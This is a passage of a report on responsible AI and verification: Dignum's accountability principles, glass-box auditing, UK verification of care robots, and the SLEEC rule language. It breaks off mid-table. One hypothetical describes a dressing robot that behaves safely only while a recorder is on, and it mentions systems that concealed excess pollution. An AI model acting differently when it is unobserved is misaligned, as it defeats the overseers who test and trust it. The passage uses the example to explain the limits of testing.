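Even careful estimates of people's values are sometimes wrong, and someone has to be accountable when software acts on a wrong one. Virginia Dignum, who sat on the EU expert group, has spent much of her career studying who that should be. She moved from Delft to Umeå University in northern Sweden in October 2018, according to NEXT Conference's *Virginia Dignum* (2018), and works there on what she calls responsible AI.

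### Three principles

Dignum argued in *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) that AI systems should be based on accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART), and defined each term in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

Accountability is the need to explain and justify a system's decisions and actions to its users and others who deal with it. Dignum adds that the explanation must follow from the algorithm that made the decision, and that the system needs a representation of the relevant values and norms. If an employer uses software to shortlist job applicants, telling rejected applicants that other candidates were stronger would not make the software accountable unless it actually ranked them on that basis.

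Responsibility covers the role of people and a system's ability to answer for its decisions and identify errors. Many people contribute to a single shortlist, including those who collected the data, wrote the software or decided to buy it. Dignum wants ways to link the system's decisions to what each person did.

Transparency is the need to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms by which a system makes decisions and learns. It also covers how people manage the data. Reproducing a decision is probably the hardest part. For example, if an employer's hiring software keeps learning, the employer can rerun a decision from March only if it has kept that month's version of the software and its data.

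Accountability, responsibility and transparency are meant to complement three properties of AI systems: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. The keynote paper *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2022) pairs them in that order. People should be accountable for how the system treats others, take responsibility for how much they automate, and be transparent about how the system adapts.

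### Responsibility stays with people

Dignum's account of responsibility shifted between the two papers. In 2017 she wrote that "no system can be truly intelligent if it cannot understand responsibility", and listed a self-driving car itself among the parties that could be to blame for an accident. By 2022 she insisted that responsible AI does not give machines responsibility or relieve people and organisations of theirs. On this view, the social part of the system, not the software, has to be ethical and trustworthy. This is close to Metzinger's complaint that only people can be trustworthy, although Dignum keeps the term "trustworthy AI".

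*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) describes how Lufthansa's prices rose by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The airline first responded that its pricing algorithm had acted autonomously. Germany's competition authority cleared Lufthansa of wrongdoing, but said that the use of an algorithm had no bearing on its decision. If the authority had accepted this excuse, any company could have escaped blame for questionable decisions by automating them.

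Both papers describe AI systems as "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users", but the 2017 paper also accepts that people cannot always predict or direct what a learning system does. "Fully under the control" is therefore too strong, and Dignum partly invites the objection that people cannot be responsible for what they could not foresee or control. The claim about responsibility does not require full control, however, because Dignum also holds people responsible for deciding to use AI in a particular setting. For example, an employer who cannot predict what a hiring tool will do has still chosen to let it sort applicants.

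Dividing the blame is harder. The 2017 list of who might be responsible for the car accident includes the car itself, the hardware makers, the software makers, the authorities that allowed the car on the road, and the owner who adjusted its settings. If the car is ruled out, each of the remaining four parties can still blame the others.

### Ethics in, by and for design

Dignum distinguishes three kinds of work on AI ethics, which Dignum (2019) presents in a set of lecture slides:

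- **Ethics in design** is about the development process. The team building the hiring tool would study how it might affect applicants and what changes when it replaces a human recruiter.
- **Ethics by design** puts ethical reasoning into the system's own behaviour. The tool might check whether a shortlist is fair before showing it to anyone.
- **Ethics for designers** concerns the integrity of the people and institutions involved, through codes of conduct, standards and certification.

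The Dutch hybrid intelligence agenda uses "accountability" and "responsibility" in the same way. VALAWAI mostly does ethics by design, whereas Dignum's slides place the ART principles under ethics in design. She still wants software that reasons about values, and in her 2022 paper she wants AI to weigh different people's priorities and explain its reasoning. But such software would only help people meet their responsibilities.

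### The glass box

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to check a system against a value without looking inside it. The "glass box" is a set of explicit limits on the system's inputs and outputs. The authors, who include Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum, also at Umeå, accept that full transparency may be impossible or undesirable, because an algorithm can be hard to explain, expensive to open up, a trade secret, or a risk to someone's privacy. Human decisions are often opaque too, and societies deal with that through audits, contracts and monitoring.

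The method has two stages. In the interpretation stage, people translate a value into norms, and the norms into requirements that a computer can test. Each translation is a statement of the form "X counts as Y in context C", which philosophers and logicians have studied in detail. A second relation links each requirement back to the norm or value it serves. In the observation stage, an observer uses formal verification, simulation or live monitoring to check whether the system meets the requirements.

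Fairness in a hiring tool is one of their examples. It could mean equal access to resources or equal opportunities, and an employer might choose the second because national law requires it. But equal opportunities can still mean several things. Under demographic parity, the tool shortlists the same share of women as of men:

$$P(S=1\mid \text{woman}) = P(S=1\mid \text{man})$$

Here *S* is 1 if the tool shortlists the applicant. Under equal odds, the shares have to match among qualified applicants (*Q* = 1) and, separately, among unqualified ones (*Q* = 0):

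$$P(S=1\mid Q=q,\ \text{woman}) = P(S=1\mid Q=q,\ \text{man}), \qquad q\in\{0,1\}$$

The paper's discussion of the hiring tool ends with this choice, but we can continue the example. Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply for jobs in one month, and the employer counts anyone with a certain certificate as qualified. Of the applicants, 100 women and 300 men have the certificate. The tool shortlists 40 women and 120 men, all with the certificate.

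| Step | Demographic parity | Equal odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | Fairness | Fairness |
| Norm | Women and men have equal opportunities | Women and men have equal opportunities |
| More concrete norm | Women and men are equally likely to make the shortlist | Equally qualified women and men are equally likely to make the shortlist |
| Requirement | Monthly rates differ by at most 5 percentage points | Monthly rates differ by at most 5 points among certificate holders, and among everyone else |
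| Observation | 10% of women, 20% of men | 40% of both among holders, none of the others |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

The same shortlist is fair under one interpretation and unfair under the other. Aler Tubella and colleagues see this as a strength, because the employer has to say which interpretation it chose, and applicants, unions or courts can then dispute the choice. They first write that the box can "guarantee" adherence to a value, but later call the check an approximation. The second description is more accurate, since passing the check shows only that the tool fits one group's interpretation of fairness.

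To compare women with men in this example, the observer needs to know each applicant's sex, which the employer may have good reasons to keep out of the tool. The observer can check for the certificate because it appears in the application. If "qualified" meant "would do the job well", the observer could not check it from the inputs and outputs, and rejected applicants would never get the chance to show it. The method therefore favours interpretations of fairness that are easy to measure.

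### How tight to make the box

A requirement is enforceable only if a machine can verify it quickly and with few resources. Some checks need a single case, while others need data about many applicants over a period. Aler Tubella and colleagues also warn that a crude box rules out many acceptable decisions, and a very specific one stops the system from adapting.

They work through these problems using the example of a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. One norm for fairness is that the bank should grant the loan if monthly payments stay below 30% of the customer's expected income. This norm is easy to check and leaves the system some freedom, because the system can still lend to a rich customer whose payments would exceed 30%. A limit on interest rates is trickier. A cap of one and a half times the central bank's rate may work in normal times, but it falls to zero if the central bank's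 rate does.

Another of their norms requires the bank to make the same decision for customers in the same five-year age bracket if their incomes differ by no more than $100 a month and their loans by no more than $5,000. This is much stricter than it looks, because a customer who earns $3,000 must get the same decision as one who earns $3,100, who must get the same as one who earns $3,200, and so on. With enough customers, the bank would have to either accept everybody in the age bracket or refuse them all. A hiring rule about applicants with "similar experience" would have the same flaw. Requiring scores to change only gradually with income or experience would avoid it.

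The researchers claim only that their method makes these norms explicit, not that the norms are the best ones. Their paper is a sketch, and they left a full formal language and working implementations to later research.

### Missing causes

An observer who sees only inputs and outputs may not learn why something went wrong. In the hiring example, women do worse overall because fewer of them have the certificate, so changing the software might be the wrong remedy. The employer could advertise the job elsewhere, or ask whether the certificate is necessary. The equal odds check can also pass when something is wrong. For example, the tool could reject every qualified woman returning from parental leave and still shortlist 40% of qualified women by choosing more of the others.

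An observer can learn a lot about causes by choosing the inputs, while passive monitoring cannot identify causes reliably. If the employer submits the same application twice and changes only the parental leave, a different result shows that the leave mattered, without anyone opening the software.

*Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) automates a related kind of questioning. An "investigator" program picks a topic, and a "suspect" program, wrapped around the system under test, answers with descriptions of what the system did. Two answers conflict if the inputs were similar but the descriptions differ. The investigator then uses formal argumentation, a branch of logic for handling conflicting claims, to decide which answers to accept.

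They tried this on a film recommender trained on a popular public dataset. The policy's only norm was that someone who enters an independent action film by a female director should get recommendations from at least ten genres. Such films are rare in the data, so the recommendations could easily be poor. In the dialogue about films by women, the suspect gave ten answers, and only three of them conflicted with no other answer. The investigator also has to compare the answers with the policy, because a recommender that always gave narrow lists would be perfectly consistent but would not comply.

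They acknowledge that this was a toy example and that tests "can only cover what the developers thought of". For example, an investigator that never asks about parental leave will not discover that it matters.

### Accountability after the harm

A monthly check on hiring finds a problem only after the tool has rejected people. This weakness is easier to see in *Contestable Black Boxes*, which proposes examining a decision when someone contests it. Each organisation would have software developers and lawyers together draft a "compliance contract", a formal list of the rules its system must follow. Regulators would ideally approve it. For Lufthansa, one rule might be that cheap seats must sell out before more expensive ones go on sale. When a customer complains, a monitor would replay the decision with the original data and the version of the software in use at the time.

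A complainant can use the contract to settle whether a decision broke a rule, whereas an explanation only describes how the system reached the decision. But the researchers note that checking every decision could be slow and expensive, and that an organisation may prefer to check only contested ones and "bear the cost of sanctions" for violations. That may be tolerable for air fares, but it is much worse for hiring, where rejected applicants rarely know how the tool treated anyone else and so have little reason to complain. The right to contest in EU data protection law also covers only decisions that rely solely on automated processing, so an employer whose recruiter approves each shortlist might escape it.

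The replies are fairly strong. Aler Tubella and colleagues allow for checking every decision, or every critical one, if the organisation will pay for it, and the system could then block a violation before it takes effect. The glass box also allows simulation, so an employer could test the tool on last year's applications before using it on this year's. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites the computer scientist Michael Winikoff, who lists three conditions for trusting autonomous systems: recourse, explanation, and verification that key properties hold. By these conditions, holding someone responsible afterwards is not enough to justify trust in a system.

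Prevention works best for rules about a single decision. One rejection can't show whether the tool favours men, so a group measure such as demographic parity always needs a record of earlier decisions, real or simulated. According to the 2020 paper, its approach is also expected to work best where the rules are clear and concern the system's own behaviour, because rules about causes and consequences are hard to formalise. This limits its use in hiring, where whether a decision is discriminatory often depends on what caused it.

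### WASP-HS and the AI Policy Lab

WASP, the large Swedish technical programme, funded the work on the glass box, with additional money from the EU. WASP-HS, the parallel programme on humanities and society, has grown since its launch. Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP–HS* gives its budget as SEK 765 million for 2019–2031, up from SEK 660 million for the period to 2028. The programme has about 250 researchers and doctoral students, around 100 of them in its graduate school.

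Their subjects range from political communication and algorithms at work to fairness in synthetic medical data. Christofer Edling, the sociologist who directs the programme, asks whether AI is "a co-worker or an appliance", and Dignum clearly considers it an appliance when it comes to blame.

WASP-HS grants have become larger and more concentrated. An early round gave SEK 96 million to 16 projects, or SEK 6 million each (Linköping University's *WASP Humanities and Society at IEI and TEMA*). In May 2025 WASP-HS put SEK 142.3 million into five research clusters, about SEK 28 million each over five years. One of them is on cultural heritage and collective memory (Uppsala University's *Anna Foka leads new research cluster on AI and cultural heritage* (2025)). A further initiative for 2026–2027, with institutes in Japan and South Africa, studies the wider changes that AI brings (Swedish Collegium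 for Advanced Study's *Human Futures* (2026)).

Joint work with engineers gets much less funding. In April 2026 WASP (2026) announced a call for two to four projects led jointly by one researcher from each programme. The call offers SEK 8 million in total, equal to about 1% of the WASP-HS budget. This seems a poor balance for anyone who wants to put the glass box into practice, because a compliance contract needs lawyers and programmers to work together.

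The AI Policy Lab is Dignum's initiative at Umeå. The university announced it in January 2024 to study how policy can deal with the effects of AI on people and society (Umeå University, 2024). Its main joint product is *Roadmap for AI Policy Research* (Tucker, Dignum and Régis, 2025), a research agenda produced with the Canadian institute Mila that calls for policy based on evidence and on the well-being of people and the planet. Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that Dignum argued at the launch in June 2025 that AI is a product of human choices, not an inevitable force like the weather. A summit in Delft followed in November.

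The lab also comments on legislation. *Pioneering Research in and for AI Policy* lists an article with "Simplification or Dilution?" in its title about the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The group also continues to produce academic work, including a 2026 paper at the hybrid intelligence conference that the Dutch centre founded (Umeå University's *Responsible artificial intelligence*). The influence of roadmaps and summits on policy is hard to trace.

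Dignum is also a senior adviser to the Wallenberg Foundations, according to Mondai's *Global AI Policy Research Summit 2025* (2025). Much of Sweden's work on responsible AI depends on this one group of donors, though her advisory role does not discredit her research.

### Who has applied the principles?

There is much more evidence that researchers use the principles than that organisations do. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a literature review, calls the ART framework "widely adopted", but finds that few of the studies it covers cite responsibility as a principle. It suggests that researchers may treat responsibility as part of accountability, which is awkward for Dignum, whose most distinctive claim is about responsibility.

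Two works turn the principles into questions for companies. *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019) proposes that researchers ask developers whether they feel responsible and who they think is responsible. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), a study of several companies, distinguishes accountability, which comes from outside pressure, from responsibility, which comes from within. This distinction is useful because an employer could publish its fairness tests only to satisfy a regulator. But using these principles to study companies does not show that the companies adopted them.

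The version of the glass box closest to a real organisation's practice is for military surveillance drones, with norms based on existing Dutch Ministry of Defence rules. It checks what operators and drones do before take-off and after landing, for example whether the route crossed a restricted zone. So far this version is a computer model of the procedure. A stronger test would be for an employer or a bank to publish its requirements, run the observer for a year, and report how many violations it found and what changed as a result.

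The terms "accountability", "responsibility" and "transparency" have been more successful in education. In Britain, UKRI funds a doctoral training centre in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI at the University of Bath.

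## The UK Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme and verification

Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme funded work that included research on proving that a machine's design meets a requirement before anyone relies on it, whereas the Swedish glass box checks a system from the outside. Much of the programme was about machines that act in the physical world, such as drones, driverless cars and care robots.

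The University of Southampton led the programme's hub with Nottingham and King's College London. The hub ran from September 2020 to August 2024 (King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*) and coordinated six research nodes. UKRI awarded the nodes to Bristol (functionality), Edinburgh (governance and regulation), York (resilience), Heriot-Watt (trust), Lancaster (security) and Leicester (verifiability). The Verifiability Node received £3 million (University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System*), about a tenth of the programme's money.

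### Deserving trust and having it

The hub wanted autonomous systems to be "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice", in the words of Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*. A system is trustworthy if good evidence supports relying on it, and trusted if people do rely on it.

One of the programme's main test cases was a robot arm that helps people put on a jacket. A user who trusts the robot because it has a friendly voice could get hurt if nobody has tested what it does when a sleeve catches. Another user might refuse help from a thoroughly tested robot and miss out on a useful machine. Horizon's page gives genetically modified crops and fracking as examples of how public opinion can affect a whole industry.

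According to the *Final Report* (2024) of the Security Node (TAS-S), people's trust in autonomous systems correlated with their trust in regulators and manufacturers and with their own experience. Trusting a regulator is sensible for someone who cannot read a proof. But it means that a survey of public trust provides little evidence about the machine itself, so someone still has to produce that evidence by other means.

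### Reliability and beneficiality

Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) write in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* that evidence of trustworthiness should cover a system's reliability, meaning that it does what it should, and its beneficiality, meaning that it acts for our benefit. Beneficiality depends on why the system acts as well as on what it does. Their example is the robot in the film *The Terminator*, which would be less dangerous if it were less reliable. They also mention real systems that polluted more than the law allowed without making this visible.

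Suppose two dressing robots both slow down when the user says "ouch", one to avoid causing pain and the other to avoid recorded complaints. They behave identically in every test where the recorder is on, but only the first slows down when the recorder is off. A tester could find this difference by switching off the recorder, so in principle behaviour is enough to tell the robots apart. But nobody can test every situation, and knowing a system's goals helps to predict what it will do in untested ones.

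This only works if the goals are available to check. The node's researchers at Manchester work on agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, known as BDI agents. A belief here is a stored statement about the world, and an intention is something the program has committed itself to doing. An earlier project, Verifiable Autonomy, extended model checking to such agents, including checks of legal and ethical requirements (Autonomy and Verification Network). For the dressing robot, one requirement might be

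$$\Box\,(B\,\text{pain} \rightarrow \neg I\,\text{pull})$$

which means that it is always the case (□) that if the robot believes (*B*) the user is in pain, it does not intend (*I*) to keep pulling. A model checker works through every state the agent can reach and either confirms the rule or returns a sequence of events that breaks it. Mousavi and colleagues report that the node has verified agents against human-level rules, such as those for road junctions, and against ethical concerns.

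The proof is about what the robot believes, so if its microphone fails and it never comes to believe that the user is in pain, it can keep pulling without breaking the rule. Someone also has to decide which goals count as beneficial, and the people who buy a care robot may not want the same things as the people it dresses.

### Why one method is not enough

The node's researchers argue that developers cannot and should not rely on a single method of verification. This is roughly how the main ones would apply to the dressing robot:

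| Method | How it works | What it could show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model checking | Software explores every state of a model | The robot never intends to pull while it believes the user is in pain | The model may leave out something important |
| Theorem proving | A computer checks a proof from stated assumptions | The arm stays below a speed limit from any starting position | The real motors may not fit the assumptions |
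| Simulation | The robot's software runs in a virtual world | How often a sleeve snags in thousands of attempts | Virtual cloth and people are simpler than real ones |
| Runtime monitoring | Software compares the working robot with a rule | The force on the sleeve has just passed its limit | It finds a problem only when it is already happening |

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of why combining verification methods matters. Researchers checked a robot arm for capturing space debris against 20 requirements, using proofs, runtime monitors, simulation and a physical test rig. The monitors caught faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. But the limits of the real hardware affected some requirements that the arm had seemed to meet in simulation.

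In another case, a robot hands a person the legs of a table they are assembling. Researchers studied this task with formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of each method to correct the models and requirements used in the others.

It is still unclear how to combine the results of different verification methods. Farrell and colleagues ask whether different methods justify different levels of confidence, whether anyone can calculate an overall confidence figure, and whether two methods that appear to check the same property really do. The Verifiability Node worked on part of this problem by translating different notations into a common mathematical framework, Unifying Theories of Programming, which it implemented in the theorem prover Isabelle.

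### What researchers proved about the dressing robot

Before proving anything, researchers have to state exactly what the robot should do. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, took 146 requirements written in ordinary English, which came from an analysis of the robot's hazards, and rewrote them in a structured notation developed by NASA. Some requirements turned out to contain several obligations and others to duplicate each other, which left 117. (Rules for social and ethical norms need a notation of their own.)

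Vague words in the requirements also had to be replaced with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. Detecting possible collisions "with a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9, so a robot could miss one potential collision in ten and still comply. The figures came from an expert's experience of laboratory experiments. They are a reasonable start, and stating them explicitly lets others challenge them, but 0.9 seems low for a machine that touches frail people.

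*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) studies one hazard, a garment that snags. Its model has ten states, such as dressing, possible snag, asking the user for help and aborting, with probabilities for moving between them. The robot must abort less than 10% of the time and complete the task at least 90% of the time. The Verifiability and Resilience nodes funded the work.

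A model checker would normally have to run again whenever a probability changed, which is too slow for a robot in the middle of dressing someone. Rafiq and colleagues instead had it produce formulas in advance. With the other settings fixed, the probability that a snag gets worse undetected is

$$P = \frac{99 - 98\,p_2 - 100\,p_2\,p_3}{100 - 88\,p_2}$$

where *p*<sub>2</sub> is the chance at each step that the robot notices a possible snag, and *p*<sub>3</sub> is the chance that it then keeps watching without acting. If *p*<sub>3</sub> is 0.1, raising *p*<sub>2</sub> from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the risk from 80% to 43%.

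The robot would update such probabilities as it works by averaging its initial estimate with what it observes. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance of a snag and gives this estimate the weight of ten observations. If it then sees four snags in ten attempts and counts every attempt equally, its new estimate is 25%. The actual method gives recent observations more weight. The robot then puts the new estimates into the formulas and slows down or stops if the risk is too high.

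The formula above is correct for the published model, which I take to be the main thing the researchers proved.

That result describes the model, which has problems. Rafiq and colleagues label settings "safe" if the risk of undetected escalation is below 50%. But in their model every undetected escalation ends in an aborted task, so the risk must be below 10% to meet their own requirement.

They also write that the risk rises with *p*<sub>3</sub>, but in the formula it falls. With *p*<sub>2</sub> at 0.8, the risk drops from 70% to 43% as *p*<sub>3</sub> goes from 0 to 0.1. This happens because the modelled task lasts only two steps, and a robot that is still watching a possible snag when time runs out counts as having finished. The 90% requirement is also too easy to meet, because the model lets an aborted task restart any number of times, so even a very clumsy robot would eventually succeed.

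A model checker cannot catch mistakes like these because it assumes the model is accurate. Nobody has proved that the physical robot is safe. Rafiq and colleagues tested its basic reactions to snags in physical trials, but they evaluated the formulas only by calculation, and they acknowledge that the model does not fully capture the arm's continuous movement.

The node's other main test case is a drone that finds a fire on the wall of a building, flies up to it and sprays it. Researchers model its software in RoboChart, a robot-software notation with a precise mathematical meaning. RoboChart's tools translate models into input for model checkers, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026). For the drone, researchers also generate simulations and test whether its behaviour conforms to the model. Farrell and colleagues still list uncertain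 perception, the assurance of learned sensing and permission to operate as open problems.

### Learned components

Other systems with learned components share the drone's problem with perception. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a learned component's behaviour comes from millions of parameters rather than explicit rules, so there is no design to check in the usual sense.

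Researchers can verify some neural networks directly. A typical proof shows that no small change to a particular image will change the network's answer. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose developers verified the networks that interpret its sonar. They say that scale remains a difficulty, as does stating the property to be proved. A driver understands "avoid collisions with pedestrians", but nobody has a formula for which pixels make up a pedestrian.

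Another option is to fit a system that learns by trial and error with a "shield" that blocks any action that would break a safety rule. This doesn't require understanding the network, but the shield needs a correct model of the system's surroundings to identify unsafe actions.

Developers can also treat the network as a part with a known failure rate. Calinescu, Yaman and colleagues (2025) do this for a dressing robot in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*. The robot has two classifiers that judge the user's state, one fast and moderately accurate, the other slower but more accurate. The model includes both, so a model checker can calculate how the choice between them affects the whole task. This is probably the most practical approach for now, but the result is only as accurate as the measured error rates, which may not hold for a user unlike those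 in the test data.

None of this shows that a system is beneficial. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains that researchers can read a BDI agent's intentions directly, but can only find evidence that a learned agent behaves as if it intended something. The node's most distinctive idea therefore works best on AI quite unlike today's most capable systems. Developers can keep the decisions in an explicit agent and use learning only for perception, but then the agent's beliefs are only as reliable as the network that supplies them.

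### A store of verified parts

Mousavi and colleagues envision a long-term "verified autonomy store". A developer would submit a component, such as a route planner, and the store would verify it before release and again after every update. Buyers would get the software together with models of it, the platforms and environments it suits, the properties it satisfies and the verification evidence. Results from real use would update that evidence. The store is meant to spread the high cost of verification over many users.

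A system built from verified components is not automatically verified. One way to connect the components is to specify what each one assumes and what it guarantees. If a camera module guarantees the position of the user's arm to within two centimetres, but the planner assumes it is accurate to within one centimetre, the two should not be combined, even if both passed every check. The store would have to detect such mismatches and any changes in the surroundings that make an old assumption false.

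The store was still a vision when the programme held its closing showcase in March 2024. According to TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the node's stand presented "a unifying framework to quickly and easily verify complex autonomous systems", with no mention of a store.

### Final outputs and Responsible AI UK

The showcase had more than 20 stands, including robot swarms, a robot that helps autistic children understand cause and effect, and an AI jazz quartet. One of the more practical projects was DAISY, which applies rules written by clinicians to help sort patients in emergency departments. A clinician makes the final decision and can examine the reasoning. Farrell and colleagues report that nobody had evaluated it with real patients as of June 2026.

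The Security Node counted 62 publications by October 2024, contributed to an international standard on the ethics of automated vehicles, and produced an AI security company, Mindgard. The Verifiability Node helped design standards on transparency and fail-safe systems. The TAS Functionality Node concluded that machines whose functions change over time raise new problems for specification, verification and regulation. For example, a proof about one version of a machine's software may not cover a later version.

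Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) overlapped with the programme's last year and had the same leader, Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton. It moved the focus from autonomous machines to AI in general, and from engineering towards policy, skills and public involvement. The large projects listed on RAi UK's website study how the police use uncertain AI predictions, the limits of language models in medicine, and ways for non-experts to audit AI for harm. The auditing project took its approach to responsible innovation from the TAS hub.

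RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 157 publications and 36 influences on policy by August 2025. Its researchers answered government consultations on copyright and human rights, and contributed to the International AI Safety Report. These figures measure activity, so it is hard to tell from them whether any AI system became safer.

Verification is a smaller part of the new programme, although Radu Calinescu, who led the Resilience Node, runs one of its projects. This is understandable, because a language model that summarises medical notes does not have a short list of states to explore. But police forces and hospitals also need evidence that a system meets its requirements, and an audit by the people it affects cannot provide all of that evidence. Bashar Nuseibeh, a software engineer who became RAi UK's research chair in July 2025, wants the programme to contribute more to "dependable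 and trusted AI engineering".

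## From ethical principle to checkable rule: the SLEEC language

A requirement such as "respect the user's autonomy" is too imprecise for a proof. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have developed a language called SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) for writing such requirements as rules that software can check. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) proposed the approach as a "proof of concept" in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. They start from a broad principle such as dignity and ask what it requires in a particular setting. In adult care, it might mean addressing someone as Professor or Rabbi, letting them make their own tea, or helping them put on religious vestments. They call dignity a norm, but in this report's terms it is a value, and the rules they derive from it are norms.

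The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme funded much of the later work. Its Resilience Node supported the formal language described in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) and a tool for checking whole sets of rules, described in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024). Both papers also acknowledge the Verifiability Node's grant. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the process and acknowledges the Resilience Node and a Responsible AI UK project.

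### The form of a rule

A SLEEC rule has this basic form, with the optional parts in square brackets:

```
when EVENT [and condition] then RESPONSE [within time]
    unless condition [then OTHER RESPONSE]
```

An event, such as a smoke alarm going off, happens at a particular moment. Conditions depend on "measures", which are values the robot can read at any time, such as the room temperature or whether someone is nearby. The response can also be a ban on an event, which must have a time limit so that it does not disable the event permanently. The keyword "otherwise" gives a fallback if the robot misses a deadline.

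The "unless" clause is called a defeater, a term from philosophy for a consideration that cancels or outweighs a reason. A rule can have several defeaters. For example, one rule requires the dressing robot to open the curtains within 60 seconds when a user asks. If she is underdressed, the robot must instead refuse within 30 seconds, but if she is also very distressed, it must open them. When several defeaters apply, the last one in the list takes precedence. If that one has no response attached, the rule requires nothing.

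The order of the defeaters therefore sets priorities between values. Here, relieving distress comes before privacy. This ranking is a small part of a value system, but it covers only one situation, and the same stakeholders could rank the two values differently in another rule.

### From capabilities to rules

Calinescu and colleagues divide the process into five stages: listing the system's capabilities, eliciting rules, checking that the rules are well formed, implementing them, and verifying the result. Their example is ALMI, a prototype home robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments.

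Developers list capabilities first because each one can raise an ethical concern or help address one. A camera lets the robot notice a fall, but it also threatens privacy. The ALMI team worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose two tasks for the robot: helping to cook a simple pasta dish and calling for help after a fall or fire. The researchers then considered ethical frameworks, which led them to add the capability to check whether a person who has fallen assents to a call.

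In the second stage, ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others choose the relevant principles and find a "proxy" for each, meaning something concrete that can stand in for it. For autonomy, the proxy is assent, which the robot detects through voice recognition. These are three of the resulting rules:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | She is occupied: remind her later |
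| R2 | The smoke alarm goes off | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | – |
| R3 | Someone is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | She does not assent: do not call for 4 minutes |

Each rule looks reasonable on its own, but R2 and R3 can conflict. If the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call, R3 bars one until minute 4. If the smoke alarm then goes off at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, so the robot cannot obey both rules.

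More generally, if the bar lasts *b* minutes and the alarm goes off *s* minutes after the fall, the rules clash whenever

$$s + 2 \le b$$

because the deadline for the call then passes before the bar ends. With a four-minute bar, any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall causes a clash. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the bar to one minute. In the example, the robot could then call at any time between minute 1 and minute 3. (Their prose gives the original bar as three minutes, but their table of rules gives four, which is the figure used here.)

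The shorter bar solves the problem only if the fall comes first. Suppose the smoke alarm goes off at minute 0, and at minute 1.5, before the robot has called, the user falls and refuses help. R2 requires a call by minute 2, but the new bar forbids one until minute 2.5. A robot that called immediately after the alarm would avoid this conflict, but R2 allows it to wait. The planned implementation gives the smoke alarm priority over the bar, which would work, but the written rules don't include that priority. It could be added to R3 as a second defeater that lifts the bar if there is already smoke.

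### What the two checkers find

The third stage uses two kinds of software. The first, which Getir Yaman and colleagues developed, compares rules in pairs. It translates each rule into a small process that allows some sequences of events and blocks others, then runs two processes together and searches for a point where they cannot continue together.

In one example, a rule requires a firefighting drone to fly home within a minute if its battery is critical and there is no sign of fire. Another rule forbids it to fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. The checker returned a sequence of events in which the battery becomes critical, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and after another 47 seconds the drone must fly home but is forbidden to. The checker also finds redundant rules, such as a rule to sound the alarm when another rule already requires the alarm within two seconds in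 the same circumstances.

Some problems appear only when three or more rules combine. For example, one rule might require the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, a second to give a signal as soon as it receives the request, and a third to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, though neither does so alone. Feng and colleagues therefore translate the whole set of rules into logic and check whether any sequence of events satisfies every rule.

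Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, also compares the rules with two lists that people write: purposes the system must be able to achieve, and harms it must avoid. If *L*(*R*) is the set of all behaviours that the rules allow, the rules are over-restrictive for a purpose *p* when

$$L(R) \cap L(p) = \varnothing$$

which means that the system cannot achieve the purpose without breaking a rule. They are insufficient against a harm *c* when

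$$L(R) \cap L(c) \neq \varnothing$$

which means that the system can cause the harm while obeying every rule. For example, suppose a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It will be gone after 25 minutes at most, so the rules are over-restrictive if one of its purposes is to stay with her for half an hour.

ALMI's rules have a more serious fault of this kind. An unconscious user cannot assent, so R3 bars the robot from calling for help when she needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues write that the robot could then never call for her. This is slightly overstated, because the bar ends after four minutes, but no rule requires a call after that. They revise R3 so that the bar applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot must then be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise a reply, and because this capability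 is new, the developers have to return to the first stage.

### Nine sets of rules

Feng and colleagues tried their checker on 233 rules for nine systems, including ALMI, the dressing robot, the DAISY system for emergency departments and a drone that looks for tree disease. It took less than a minute per system and found these problems:

| Problem | What it means | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
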